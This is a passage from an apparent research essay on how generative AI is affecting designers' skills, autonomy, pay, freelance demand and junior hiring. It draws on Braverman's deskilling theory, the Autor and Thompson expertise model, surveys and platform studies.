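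Cha and colleagues' workshops may have encouraged people to talk about conflict. Each participant worked through one of three invented situations, such as a boss ordering a team to adopt AI, written to bring out tensions the researchers knew from earlier research. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts. In their findings, they report that "some workers" thought AI contributes to deskilling, but in their discussion they write that workers "more often" experienced adoption as deskilling, a loss of craft or a threat to their roles. "Some workers" is the safer wording because the study had 15 participants.

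Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, studied what UX practitioners had already written, to avoid suggesting ideas to them. They collected more than 120 articles, as well as 62 Reddit posts and 1,575 comments, from the previous three years. The writers were largely positive about AI's effect on productivity. One treated ChatGPT as a junior designer and constantly discussed ideas with it. Others said AI was little help to anyone who did not already understand design, or that checking its work used up the time it saved.

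Shukla and colleagues connect these comments to Bainbridge's ironies of automation and warn that designers may lose skills they need. But none of the practitioners they quote reports having lost a skill. The warning comes mostly from older research on automation, and Shukla and colleagues suggest that practitioners may not foresee the loss. They also acknowledge that AI may have written some of the posts.

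### Work that managers do not count

Several of Cha and colleagues' participants described rewriting prompts and finding and correcting errors, work that does not show in the finished design. One said he had to do a lot of "hidden trials" before ChatGPT gave him anything relevant. Two said that constant checking had increased their workload, including the designer who had called himself ten times better. He also complained that his company wanted him to generate interfaces with AI although the results were "currently trash". He may have had different tools or tasks in mind each time, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much AI helps a designer.

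Their employers were unlikely to notice this work. Companies often counted sign-ups or downloads, which show whether people have tried a tool but not whether it saves them time. Unrecorded checking could distort the calculation in the studio example, where AI was cheaper than a junior only if the senior designer spent less than 10 hours checking. If she spends 14 hours but records 6, the studio will think it has saved money and may use the wrong number to plan the next job.

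In a survey by UserTesting, a company that sells user testing, 91% of designers said their work moved faster with AI, but only 15% felt "much more confident" in its quality. The second figure leaves out designers who felt slightly more confident, and the company benefits if designers think they need more testing.

A research manager interviewed by Cha and colleagues described an error he had caught at a previous job. A coworker had fed large datasets into an AI tool and got results that looked plausible but were wrong. The manager noticed because he knew quantitative research himself. This fits the argument that checking takes much the same knowledge as doing the work, but people can only report errors that somebody found.

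### Pressure from above and choices from below

Managers made most of the formal decisions about AI tools in the workshops. A consultant who managed a team said that some of its members objected to AI on ethical grounds, and that "we literally have to push them to use it". This resembles the pressure from management that Braverman described, although the consultant was pushing her team to use a tool rather than dividing up their jobs.

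Other accounts describe less purposeful managers. One participant thought leaders were pursuing innovation "for innovation's sake". Another said approval for a tool sometimes arrived in the seventh week of an eight-week project. Meanwhile, people tried tools at weekends and recommended them to one another. Kennedy thought CAD had similarly bewildered managers.

Employers can also get people to use AI without ordering them to. Abrahamsen and Sjödell (2026), in *A survey of generative AI adoption amongst industrial design experts*, interviewed 20 industrial designers with between 8 and more than 40 years of experience. They found that pressure from above for speed and efficiency led designers to adopt AI tools quickly on their own initiative. This is close to Burawoy's idea of consent, since the employer sets the pace and the designer chooses to use AI to meet it. A designer in this position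 might truthfully tell a researcher that nobody made her stop sketching, even though pressure from her employer contributed to her choice.

Abrahamsen and Sjödell conclude that designers risk handing over some of their thinking and losing control over *micro-decisions*. A designer sketching a kettle, for example, decides how thick the handle is, where its curve begins and how it meets the body. She may make dozens of such decisions without being aware of it. If she generates a picture of a kettle instead, it comes with those decisions already made, and she will reconsider only the ones she notices. Experienced designers can probably tell when they have less control over a shape, but the people who use their kettles are the ones who can judge whether the kettles are worse as a result.

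Image generators raised similar concerns in Süner-Pla-Cerdà, Şen and colleagues' *Designer experiences and perspectives on the role of generative AI* (2025). In five workshops, 32 industrial designers and design students tried the generators and then discussed them, and the researchers compared the discussions with their own notes and the participants' pictures. They describe adoption as depending on how communication, automation and designers' autonomy interact. These can conflict. For example, a realistic picture may help a designer explain her kettle to a client, but the client may then become attached to a handle she never chose.

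Teams can also stop making decisions together. A senior UX designer told Cha and colleagues that her coworkers had begun to accept AI's answers as a shortcut because the answers were "less political" than a colleague's opinion. She missed the arguments, which had made people think harder and reach agreement. If her experience is common, fewer people will take part in deciding what to make.

### Skills that designers guard and skills they borrow

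Designers are more willing to give up some skills than others. For his thesis, *Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work*, Dowsett (2026) interviewed 56 designers in the UK from November 2023, and 44 of them again nine to twelve months later. He uses the term *signature skills* for abilities that people have spent years developing and closely identify with. The closer AI's abilities seemed to designers' own signature skills, the less useful they found it and the less willing they were to accept it. Yet they readily used AI for the signature skills of other professions, which Dowsett calls "creative trespassing". A graphic designer might refuse to generate a logo but let AI write the slogan beneath it.

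This pattern counts against the prediction that designers will lose the ability to do their own work unaided, because they would keep practising the skills that matter most to them. But it would make oversight harder, because the graphic designer would rely on AI for slogans, which she is less qualified to judge than logos.

Expertise, rather than pride, may be why designers think AI is worse at their work than at other people's. A graphic designer can see what is wrong with a generated logo but may miss what is wrong with a generated slogan, so AI will seem worse at her job than at a copywriter's even if it is equally good at both. Researchers could test this by asking designers to rate logos without telling them which ones AI made. If their low opinion of AI's logos disappeared, pride would be the better explanation.

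Dowsett groups designers' responses to AI into three. Some designers competed with it by relying on their own design skill. Others cherry-picked, using it only for certain tasks. Others changed course and emphasised what was human about their work. People's judgements of AI also shifted under pressure from colleagues, clients and the technology, so a single interview may record an unusually hopeful or gloomy view. Interviewing people twice helps, but twelve did not take part in the second round, and any who had left design would have given a different account. The tools have also improved a great deal since those interviews. A designer who could choose to make logos without AI in 2024 may now have an employer who expects her to generate them.

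When interface designers describe borrowing a skill from AI, it is most often coding. A few minutes before he spoke to Cha and colleagues, the designer who feared for his core skills had submitted code for his company's product, although he did not know how to program. He said he needed only a review from an engineer, and he expected this to make junior engineers easy to replace within a year. But he still depended on a colleague who could read code, and today's junior engineers are the people who would learn to do those reviews if they were not replaced.

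His job had grown, which is evidence against the prediction that employers will split design work into narrower jobs, but it may have grown by taking work from other people. Two designers in the same study worried about the content designers who write the words in an interface, because their company was pushing to adopt language models quickly. Both thought these colleagues did more than write; for example, they made sure every screen included legally required wording. A designer who uses a language model to write the text may not know that this is part of the job.

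In a survey by Designer Fund and Foundation Capital, designers who used AI for coding and prototyping were more likely than others to say that AI had made them feel more creative and capable. They may have been more confident to begin with, and they were describing what they could do with AI's help. Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech* presents the survey as an answer to people who think designers are losing their craft, because designers in technology companies are doing, owning and shipping more than a year earlier. But a designer can produce more and take on more responsibility while her own drawing gets worse. Respondents also worried that speed left too little time for ideas to develop, and that outsourcing parts of the process might limit how younger designers develop judgement.

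### Losing standing without losing skill

In *The naked designer*, an essay published by Microsoft Design, a designer writes that they can "build anything now" but are still afraid. After so long "behind the craft", they do not know what would be left without it. The writer says their ability has grown, but they have lost self-respect.

Some designers don't see making things as the source of their worth. A designer quoted by Aalto University says it is "not the mechanical work that creates value" but the ideas and the end result. A designer who believes this might be relieved to give up layout. But AI also proposes ideas, and Dowsett found that designers regarded solving problems and generating ideas as part of who they were. The pharmacy designer might give up spacing and lettering without regret, then feel much worse when her manager prefers the AI's plan for the whole reordering process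 to hers.

Recognition from an employer may matter as much to designers as the work itself. According to Juicebox's *What 906 designers told Figma*, 67% of designers whose companies had put more emphasis on craft in the past year reported greater job satisfaction. Designers whose leaders engaged with their work and helped them develop were twice as likely to be satisfied. Figma sells design software, and companies that value craft may also treat their staff well in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a designer can lose standing gradually. Well before her pay is cut, she may feel less valued if her manager once admired her carefully drawn screens and now asks only when the next ten will be ready.

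### How common these views are

Surveys reach more people than interviews do, but many come from organisations with something to sell, and few ask directly about skill. *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026), by contrast, comes from DIGIT Lab, a publicly funded research centre at the University of Exeter. It surveyed 500 creative professionals in the UK and found that 81% of designers and 63% of writers and journalists thought AI dulled creativity. Across all the professions surveyed, 70% worried that AI would limit opportunities or replace roles.

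The wording of the questions weakens these results. DIGIT Lab says that 78% of respondents believe AI is making creative work feel soulless. According to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*, the question was whether AI-generated work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences". This question combines two claims and encourages agreement. It is also about AI's output, so a designer could agree without believing that her own ability has suffered.

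DIGIT Lab's figures on AI use are also hard to reconcile. It reports that 94% of all respondents used AI in some part of their process, but only 52% of designers did. If both figures come from the same question, at most about 30 respondents did not use AI. Since that group would include 48% of the designers, the survey would have had little more than 60 designers at most. A percentage based on so few people could easily be off by ten points.

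Designer Fund and Foundation Capital surveyed a much larger sample, more than 900 designers in over 60 countries (Designer Fund, 2026). Both are investors and would benefit if designers and their employers were enthusiastic about new tools. Most respondents were product designers at technology companies who worked closely with engineers, according to Descript's *AI in design work*. Their optimism may be typical of that group, but it is little evidence of what packaging designers or architects think.

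In Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), younger creatives were the least excited about AI, while mid-career professionals were among the most enthusiastic. Adobe sells AI tools to both groups, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. The finding suggests that comfort with AI may depend less on age than on professional confidence, stability and experience. That would fit what Li and co-workers heard from senior designers, who already had skills and reputations that AI could support.

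The most direct survey evidence about lost skill comes from D&AD, a non-profit organisation that gives awards for design and advertising. For its *AI & Creativity Report 2026*, researchers spoke to 197 creative leaders, including founders, creative directors, producers and lecturers. Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that sells images, sponsored the work. Half of the respondents had noticed a growing "skill atrophy", according to *D&AD Festival 2026*, an attendee's account of a preview in May. They worried that juniors could now get from a brief to a plausible result without the failures and repeated attempts that build craft. This concern is about juniors never acquiring skills (never-skilling) rather than losing skills they had (atrophy), and the leaders were judging other people's skills.

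Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* reports that the conversations totalled 82 hours and averaged 25 minutes each. In 25 minutes, a creative director can say that juniors seem weaker, but can't establish whether they are weaker than juniors were ten years ago or whether AI is the reason. The report itself is more definite. It says that "the repetition was the curriculum" for juniors, who became seniors by producing layouts, first drafts and mock-ups.

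D&AD recommends redesigning junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness rather than preserving them as they were. A junior might then spend her first year judging generated layouts instead of drawing her own. This would work if people can learn to judge designs without making them, which the evidence on critics and editors does not settle. An executive at Shutterstock Studios says in D&AD's report that companies should use AI to remove friction but protect the parts of the process that build creative judgement. To follow this advice, companies would first have to identify those parts.

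## Pay, hiring and freelance demand for design work

Braverman expected pay to fall when employers took skill out of a job. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation can also raise pay, depending on which part of the job it takes over.

### When automation raises pay and when it lowers it

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks that every worker in it must be able to do. Some of the tasks take expertise and others take almost none. If a machine takes over the most expert tasks, people with less expertise can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the least expert tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify, so employment falls and pay rises. These changes in employment and pay are relative to the rest of the economy.

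Their main example is two American office jobs that lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost filing and basic arithmetic but kept problem-solving and the complex reconciliation of accounts. Between 1980 and 2018, their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations but kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

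Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay typically rose by about 18%. But changes in expertise explained only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations of the same broad type. The measure also works poorly for managers, whose tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans". It might underrate designers' expertise for the same reason, since "decide how patients reorder medicines" contains no rare words.

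Autor and Thompson rate an occupation by the average expertise of its tasks. To apply the model to designers, suppose the pharmacy's interface designer does four tasks, with these invented expertise scores: deciding how reordering works (8), layout and illustration (6), agreeing the wording with pharmacists (4), and resizing and producing image files (2). A graphic designer who works to her plan does the last three.

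| Average expertise of the remaining tasks | Interface designer | Graphic designer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AI takes resizing and file production | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| AI takes layout and illustration | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| AI takes both | 6.0 | 4.0 |

If AI takes over only the resizing, both designers can expect higher pay, and the chain will have less use for someone who is weak at layout but quick at exporting an icon in ten sizes. If AI takes over layout and illustration, more people can do the remaining work. That puts downward pressure on pay, especially for the graphic designer, who has lost her most expert task. If AI takes over all three, the interface designer's remaining work is more expert than it was at the start. The average expertise of the graphic designer's work is unchanged, but she has only one task left, and Autor and Thompson found that occupations that lost tasks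 tended to shrink.

Designers who use AI also have to check its output. If finding a misleading user flow takes as much expertise as designing a good one, checking could support designers' pay, provided employers recognise how hard it is.

Braverman would probably object to Autor and Thompson's assumption that a job's tasks stay together, and they do not model why the tasks would. Under the Babbage principle, a pharmacy chain could have one person decide how reordering works and pay someone else less for the rest, so only the first person would gain. Autor and Thompson also assume that customers buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper, but a pharmacy chain needs only so many reorder screens. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms needed only so much bookkeeping.

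A January 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index series estimated that the tasks people bring to Claude, the company's own model, require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 years for tasks across the economy. If those tasks disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would be less skilled on average. Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan complicated trips but would still sell tickets. Property managers' remaining work would be more skilled, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiation.

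This supports Braverman only if people hand the tasks over completely. According to Fan, Economic Index data show people working on a task with Claude in about 57% of conversations and delegating it in about 43%. The estimate is also less informative about illustration, because people use Claude mostly for text and code. It may be more informative about research and planning, where Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's designers used AI most. If AI takes those tasks, the 8 in the example is at risk too.

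### Freelance design after image generators

Freelance platforms show changes in demand early because clients buy small pieces of work and can stop at any time. Researchers usually compare how work changed over the same months for freelancers who were more and less exposed to AI, a method called *difference-in-differences*. It cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers to study the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022. Freelancers in design, image editing and art got 2.1% fewer jobs a month than they otherwise would have, and earned 5.2% less. The average freelancer in the data earned only about $200 a month on Upwork, so the loss would be around $10 a month. The true effect may be larger,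 because the data, collected in April 2023, exclude anyone who had already closed an account.

Client demand seems to have fallen further. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that image generators reduced job posts for image creation by 17%. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, that category includes graphic design, and a slump in the games industry may have contributed to the drop. The two results are compatible if some designers left the platform as posts disappeared, since those who stayed would have had less competition for the remaining work.

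A third study, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found no significant effect on image work and suggested that image generators were not yet powerful or general enough to matter. It estimated that posts fell by about 5% in the period up to August 2023, with a margin of error from an 11% fall to a 1% rise. That range includes a small loss like the one Hui and colleagues found, but not a 17% fall. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, nevertheless treats the result as contradicting Hui and colleagues.

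It is less clear which designers lost most. Hui and colleagues found no sign that good reviews or a strong record protected freelancers, and some evidence that the best were hit hardest. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary of the research, suggests that weaker freelancers with AI can come close to the quality of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. This is the same levelling effect found in the experiments, and here it reduces experts' bargaining power.

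According to *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025), Lysyakov and Viswanathan found that less capable designers left a crowdsourcing platform when image-generating AI arrived, while more capable ones moved to more complex tasks, though a top designer can stay in the market and still earn less. Teutloff and colleagues analysed more than three million job posts and found that ChatGPT's release reduced demand for the work it could replace, such as writing and translation, mainly in jobs lasting up to three weeks. Where ChatGPT seemed more likely to help workers than replace them, clients posted fewer jobs for novices.

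### Which kinds of design are growing in 2026

All these studies cover tools that are now several years old. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Upwork.

| Category of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change from a year earlier (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 |
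| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.34% | +0.04 |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 |
| Product design | 0.61% | +0.10 |

These figures could support a claim that design hiring is growing or that it is shrinking, depending on which categories are counted. The six categories together gained 0.56 points of share, but without video and animation they lost 0.82. Product design's share grew by about a fifth, though from a tiny base, while web and mobile design and art and illustration each lost more than a tenth of theirs. A category's share could also have risen while its number of posts fell, if the whole market shrank.

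Clients' use of ChatGPT only partly explains the pattern. Art and illustration made up 5.9% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, so clients may be making their own pictures. But web and mobile design made up only 0.15% and lost a larger share of job posts than art and illustration did. Clients may be generating websites with other tools, or asking one freelancer to both design and build a site and posting the job under another heading.

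The second explanation would fit Chin and colleagues' main finding. Posts that involve AI list slightly more tasks on average than other posts, and more often combine tasks that clients used to request separately. This counts against the prediction that employers will split design jobs, at least among freelancers. Fixed-price budgets for posts that involve AI are about 52% higher than those for other work in the same category and month. The higher budgets may not mean better pay, because larger projects may take longer and clients do not always pay what they advertise. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI appears to create valuable work.

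### Paid to correct what AI made

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, is much more pessimistic about freelance work. In this account, clients generate a first version with AI, find it flawed and hire a freelancer to repair it for less than they once paid for original work. The freelancer spends her time removing errors instead of practising her craft. As AI improves, clients need fewer repairs, and by then she has lost her old skill without gaining a new one that is in demand.

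Rajpal's main precedent is translation, where many translators moved from translating to correcting machine translations. Agencies discount this work, although fixing a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than translating it afresh. Rajpal also cites an experiment in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought it had taken less effort. A designer repairing a generated logo could face the same discount, because the client may think the logo was nearly finished even when she has to redraw every curve.

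The paper argues from two cases, translation and software, and offers no measurements. Its account of what clients now ask for comes from interviews that Rajpal has not yet published. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the shift towards verification is visible in experiments but "barely visible" in labour-market data. Freelancers' accounts therefore give some support to the prediction that more designers will finish or check work, but nobody has counted the hours designers spend doing so.

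Designers may have little choice about using AI tools. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 10 of the 11 who worked in design and media used AI, and 7 of the 11 said it was replacing work. One graphic designer said that a logo once took three to five days and now takes AI 15 minutes at most. Designers have to compete with that speed if they refuse to use AI, but using it may make it hard to justify charging a client for three days of work.

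### What employed designers earn

Official statistics cover far more people than the platform studies but change more slowly. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median graphic designer earned $58,910 a year in May 2023 and $61,300 in May 2024, a rise of about 4%, compared with 3% across all occupations. Median pay for web and digital interface designers fell slightly, from $98,540 to $98,090.

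This is the opposite of what we would expect if image generators were already driving down wages, because graphic designers' work is closer to what those tools produced at the time. It does not rule out a later fall. The survey leaves out self-employed people, and each year's estimate combines three years of responses, which smooths out sudden changes. The median can also rise when low-paid juniors lose their jobs, even if nobody gets a raise.

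The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that between 2024 and 2034 the number of graphic designers would grow by 2%, industrial designers by 3%, architects by 4%, and web developers and digital designers by 7%, compared with 3% for all jobs. It bases its projections largely on past trends, so they are weak evidence of how AI, which has improved quickly since 2024, will affect these jobs.

### Who will train the next designers

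Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that the same task can be routine for a senior worker and expert for a junior one. AI that writes basic code relieves senior engineers of a chore but replaces most of what junior engineers have to offer. Layout may likewise be routine for senior designers and expert work for juniors. Autor and Thompson predict lower pay for junior engineers but possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build enter the field without deep technical skills.

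In a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide, juniors acquire tacit skill by doing entry-level work alongside experts. Automating that work raises output immediately but leaves the next generation less skilled. He roughly estimates that this could reduce annual growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. AI assistants could make up part of the loss by helping people who never learned the skill, but they might also give juniors less reason to learn it.

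Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model training as an exchange in which a junior who cannot afford lessons does routine work for an expert, who teaches her in return. In the earlier studio example, the junior exchanged 32 hours of layout and finishing for training. Once a $40 tool does that work, the senior designer has less reason to teach her. The exchange can still work if AI also makes trained designers much more productive, because the training is then worth more.

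Autor and Thompson are fairly optimistic that societies would replace the lost training. They mention apprenticeships, medical residencies and flight simulators, which let novices practise under supervision before working alone. A design residency could do the same, but someone would have to pay for it. If juniors had to pay, design might become a profession for people whose parents could afford it.

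### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The best-known evidence comes from a study that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first published in August 2025, using payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks that affected everyone at a given firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed, and the job losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

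Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The adopters were hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing the ones they had.

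These results do not fit Autor and Thompson's prediction of lower pay and possibly more jobs for juniors. Firms seem to be giving the work to seniors with AI rather than to cheaper beginners. The results better fit the studio example, in which AI replaced the junior and the expensive designer stayed.

Critics doubt that AI caused the decline, because it began around the time ChatGPT came out, before most firms could have reorganised their work around the tool. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and beginners are usually hit first when hiring slows. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors control for shocks that affect a whole firm, but not for shocks that make it stop recruiting young programmers in particular. The AI adopters in Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's study may also have been firms that had hired too many juniors in 2021.

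Other researchers have found little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records and found that chatbots had no average effect larger than about 2% on earnings or hours. A small average effect is compatible with a serious loss among beginners, so the Danish result does not refute the payroll study. None of the 11 occupations was design, and the American studies give no separate estimate for designers.

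### Other reasons design work might disappear

Image generators reached the public in 2022, the same year the Federal Reserve began raising its main interest rate, which went from near zero in March to above 5% by mid-2023. Start-ups that depend on investors had less money for new products, and a company that stops launching products needs fewer designers. From 2022, American tax law also required companies to deduct software development costs over several years instead of all at once, which made new apps more expensive in the short run.

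The freelance studies compare designers with other freelancers, so the effects of a general downturn would largely cancel out, but not those of a downturn that hit games studios or app companies harder. Higher interest rates are a weaker explanation for differences between juniors and seniors at the same firm, unless the firm responded by freezing entry-level hiring, as many do.

The effect of offshoring on design jobs is especially hard to separate from the effect of AI, because AI can make offshoring easier. Suppose a pharmacy chain cuts a junior design job in Chicago and sends the work to a freelancer in Dhaka, who uses AI to write to the client in fluent English and finish the screens overnight. American payroll data would show a lost junior job, and Upwork would show a new listing. Researchers could attribute the lost job to AI and the listing to continuing demand for human designers,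 although both came from the same decision.

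## Where the comparison with craft workers fails for designers

Unlike Taylor's machinists, the freelancer in Dhaka has no employer, chose her AI tool herself, and rents it from a company that neither she nor her client controls. Braverman assumes that managers introduce the machine, keep the planning for themselves, collect what workers know and divide up the jobs of wage workers. His argument also works best for products such as machined parts, which either meet a specification or don't. Where these conditions don't hold, a designer can still lose skill or income, but the cause and the remedy may be different.

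### Who chooses the tool

Designers often bring AI into their work themselves, as some of Cha and colleagues' participants did, whereas machinists did not bring in numerical control. The share of designers using AI weekly for design tasks rose from 54% in Designer Fund's 2025 survey to 91% a year later. These figures show how fast AI spread among the kind of designers Designer Fund surveys, but not who decided to adopt it.

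Employers can limit workers' choice about whether to use AI. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), some now require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure usage. Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026) reports that workers feel pressure to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped.

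A token quota is a poor imitation of Taylor's methods. Taylor studied metal-cutting for decades before telling machinists how to do it, whereas D&AD finds that creative leaders are introducing AI tools they don't fully understand. The pharmacy designer could meet a quota by generating screens she never uses, and keep sketching. But if she and her colleagues exaggerate how much AI helps, their managers may conclude that the chain needs fewer designers.

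The source of the pressure on a designer to use AI affects what would relieve it. If her manager imposed the tool, she could try to negotiate with him. If rival firms are working faster with AI, a manager who lets her draw by hand may lose business to them, and only an agreement or rule that also covers the rivals would protect her.

### Who decides what to make

Before Taylor, a machinist planned a job and carried it out. Many designers have never had that much control. Budd (2026), in *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design*, places them between product managers, who frame the problem, and engineers, who decide what is feasible or affordable. A designer may prove that a sign-up process confuses people, and her colleagues may agree but do nothing. Budd, a design founder who now invests in start-ups, thinks AI could let designers act with less permission. The pharmacy designer might add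 the missing reorder button herself instead of waiting for an engineer. She would gain the kind of control that Taylor took from his machinists. Budd warns, however, that greater autonomy could also expose gaps in designers' abilities.

Planning can look like the safer part of a designer's job. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, argues in its *Digital Design Jahrbuch 2025* (2026) that the bottleneck will be design as a whole rather than writing code, so work will move from execution to conception. Germany's collective pay agreement for design already sets a higher minimum rate for strategic and conceptual work, €120 an hour, than for other design work, according to ndion.

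Braverman used the distinction between planning and doing to predict who would lose from a new machine. That distinction no longer predicts who will lose in design, because AI also proposes concepts. The designers Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami studied used AI more for defining problems than for finishing designs. A designer who decides how a pill dispenser should handle reordering may therefore face more competition from AI than a colleague who builds models of the dispenser.

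How designers work with an AI tool may be a better guide to their control over the work than their seniority. Qin and Cheon cite research by Holm and Lorenz, who found that AI reduced workers' autonomy at every skill level when it gave them orders. A senior designer who takes her list of tasks from an AI system could therefore have less control than a junior who uses the same system to test his own ideas.

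### Who owns what designers know

Taylor had to study machinists at work, and the company that paid for the research owned the results. An AI developer can learn from finished designs without meeting the people who made them. AGD, an association of freelance designers in Germany, describes one case in *EU-Konsultation zur DSM-RL* (2026), its answers to a European consultation on copyright. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image collections for training AI, for using one of his photographs. The case prompted some AGD members to search LAION's database for their own work.

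Designers can object in advance to commercial use of their work for AI training, but it is unclear what form the objection must take. LAION has so far argued successfully that the photographer's objection was not machine-readable. AGD replies that companies that can analyse complex data from the internet should be able to recognise an ordinary written notice. The photographer has appealed to Germany's highest civil court. Even a clear rule might not help with images that a designer has already sold, because her clients then have copies.

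Design software could also give its supplier access to unpublished work. Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025) reports that Raza Khan, a start-up founder, sued Figma in November 2025, alleging that it had trained AI on designs its customers uploaded. Figma said it used no customer data for training without explicit authorisation, according to LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training*. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026) reports that a judge sent the case to arbitration in May 2026 because Khan had accepted Figma's terms of service. The ruling does not settle whether the allegation is true.

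If a supplier did train a model on such files, the practice would be closer to Taylor's study of his machinists, since drafts show some of the choices a designer rejected. But it could hurt the designer's employer as well as the designer. The pharmacy chain would have paid for the designs, and its competitors could then rent a model trained on them. The designer could also rent the model and use it to start her own business, which a machinist could hardly have done with Midvale's lathes.

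However, her employer can gain from the model without owning it, because she loses bargaining power if a stranger can use it to do her job tolerably well. Clients sometimes also take designers' knowledge more directly. AGD says its members report a noticeable fall in orders, and that clients use their designs in prompts, including drafts that designers had supplied free to win the job. AGD gives no figures and was arguing for stronger rights, but a client with a draft and a subscription to a model could do what it describes without technical expertise.

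Copyright gives designers one reason to keep doing craft work themselves. AGD (2025) says AI-generated designs generally have no copyright protection unless a person has contributed a great deal, and AGD's *Schutzrechte KI* (2025) warns that people who work only with generative AI may have no rights to assert. A client who wants to stop competitors from copying a logo therefore has a reason to pay someone to draw at least part of it. That reason hardly applies to routine screens that nobody wants to protect.

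### One person doing several jobs

A designer who now does research, draws screens and writes code seems to have escaped the division of labour. John Bellamy Foster considers this possibility in his Monthly Review essay on AI, using Marx's idea of the *collective worker*. The term covers all the people whose combined labour makes a product, together with the knowledge built into their machines. Marx found two descriptions of the automatic factory in the work of the factory advocate Andrew Ure. In one, workers cooperate to run a system of machines. In the other, the factory is itself a vast machine and the workers are its subordinate parts. Marx thought the first could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, while the second described how capitalists used it.

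Foster reads AI the same way. He argues that it could reunite work that employers have divided, and that people educated in science and engineering could share in planning, running and improving production. But he thinks that under capitalism employers will use it to keep the work divided. Either could happen at the pharmacy chain. Its designer might use AI to take the reorder screen from patient interviews to working code, or the AI might produce the screens and send her a queue of faults to fix.

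Designers who code are evidence that some divided work is being reunited under capitalism, at least for now, though giving one person a broader job can eliminate other people's jobs. AGD says that some designers find their work easier with AI, but that this means doing without contributors such as photographers and illustrators. A brochure that once required three skilled people may then require only one, who does a wider range of work with less expertise in some of it. Salesforce's *AI in Design 2025*, a company blog post, similarly warns that hybrid roles could weaken deep expertise.

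Foster's examples of degraded work include temporary staff who scanned books for Google and the growth of gig work, but not design. His claim would be wrong for designers if large firms under pressure to cut costs used AI for years without dividing up each designer's job.

### Quality that people disagree about

An inspector can measure a machined part and reject it if it is too wide, but designers, managers and customers may disagree about whether a screen is good even after using it. Someone therefore has to judge the screen, which gives designers a role that machinists lacked once a part had a fixed specification. Most respondents to the survey by Designer Fund and Foundation Capital still trusted human design skills more than AI, though designers have an interest in thinking so.

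The person who judges a design doesn't have to be a designer. Budd describes designers having to explain that a supposed "small edge case" is what half of new users see first. Their managers had a different idea of what mattered and had the authority to act on it.

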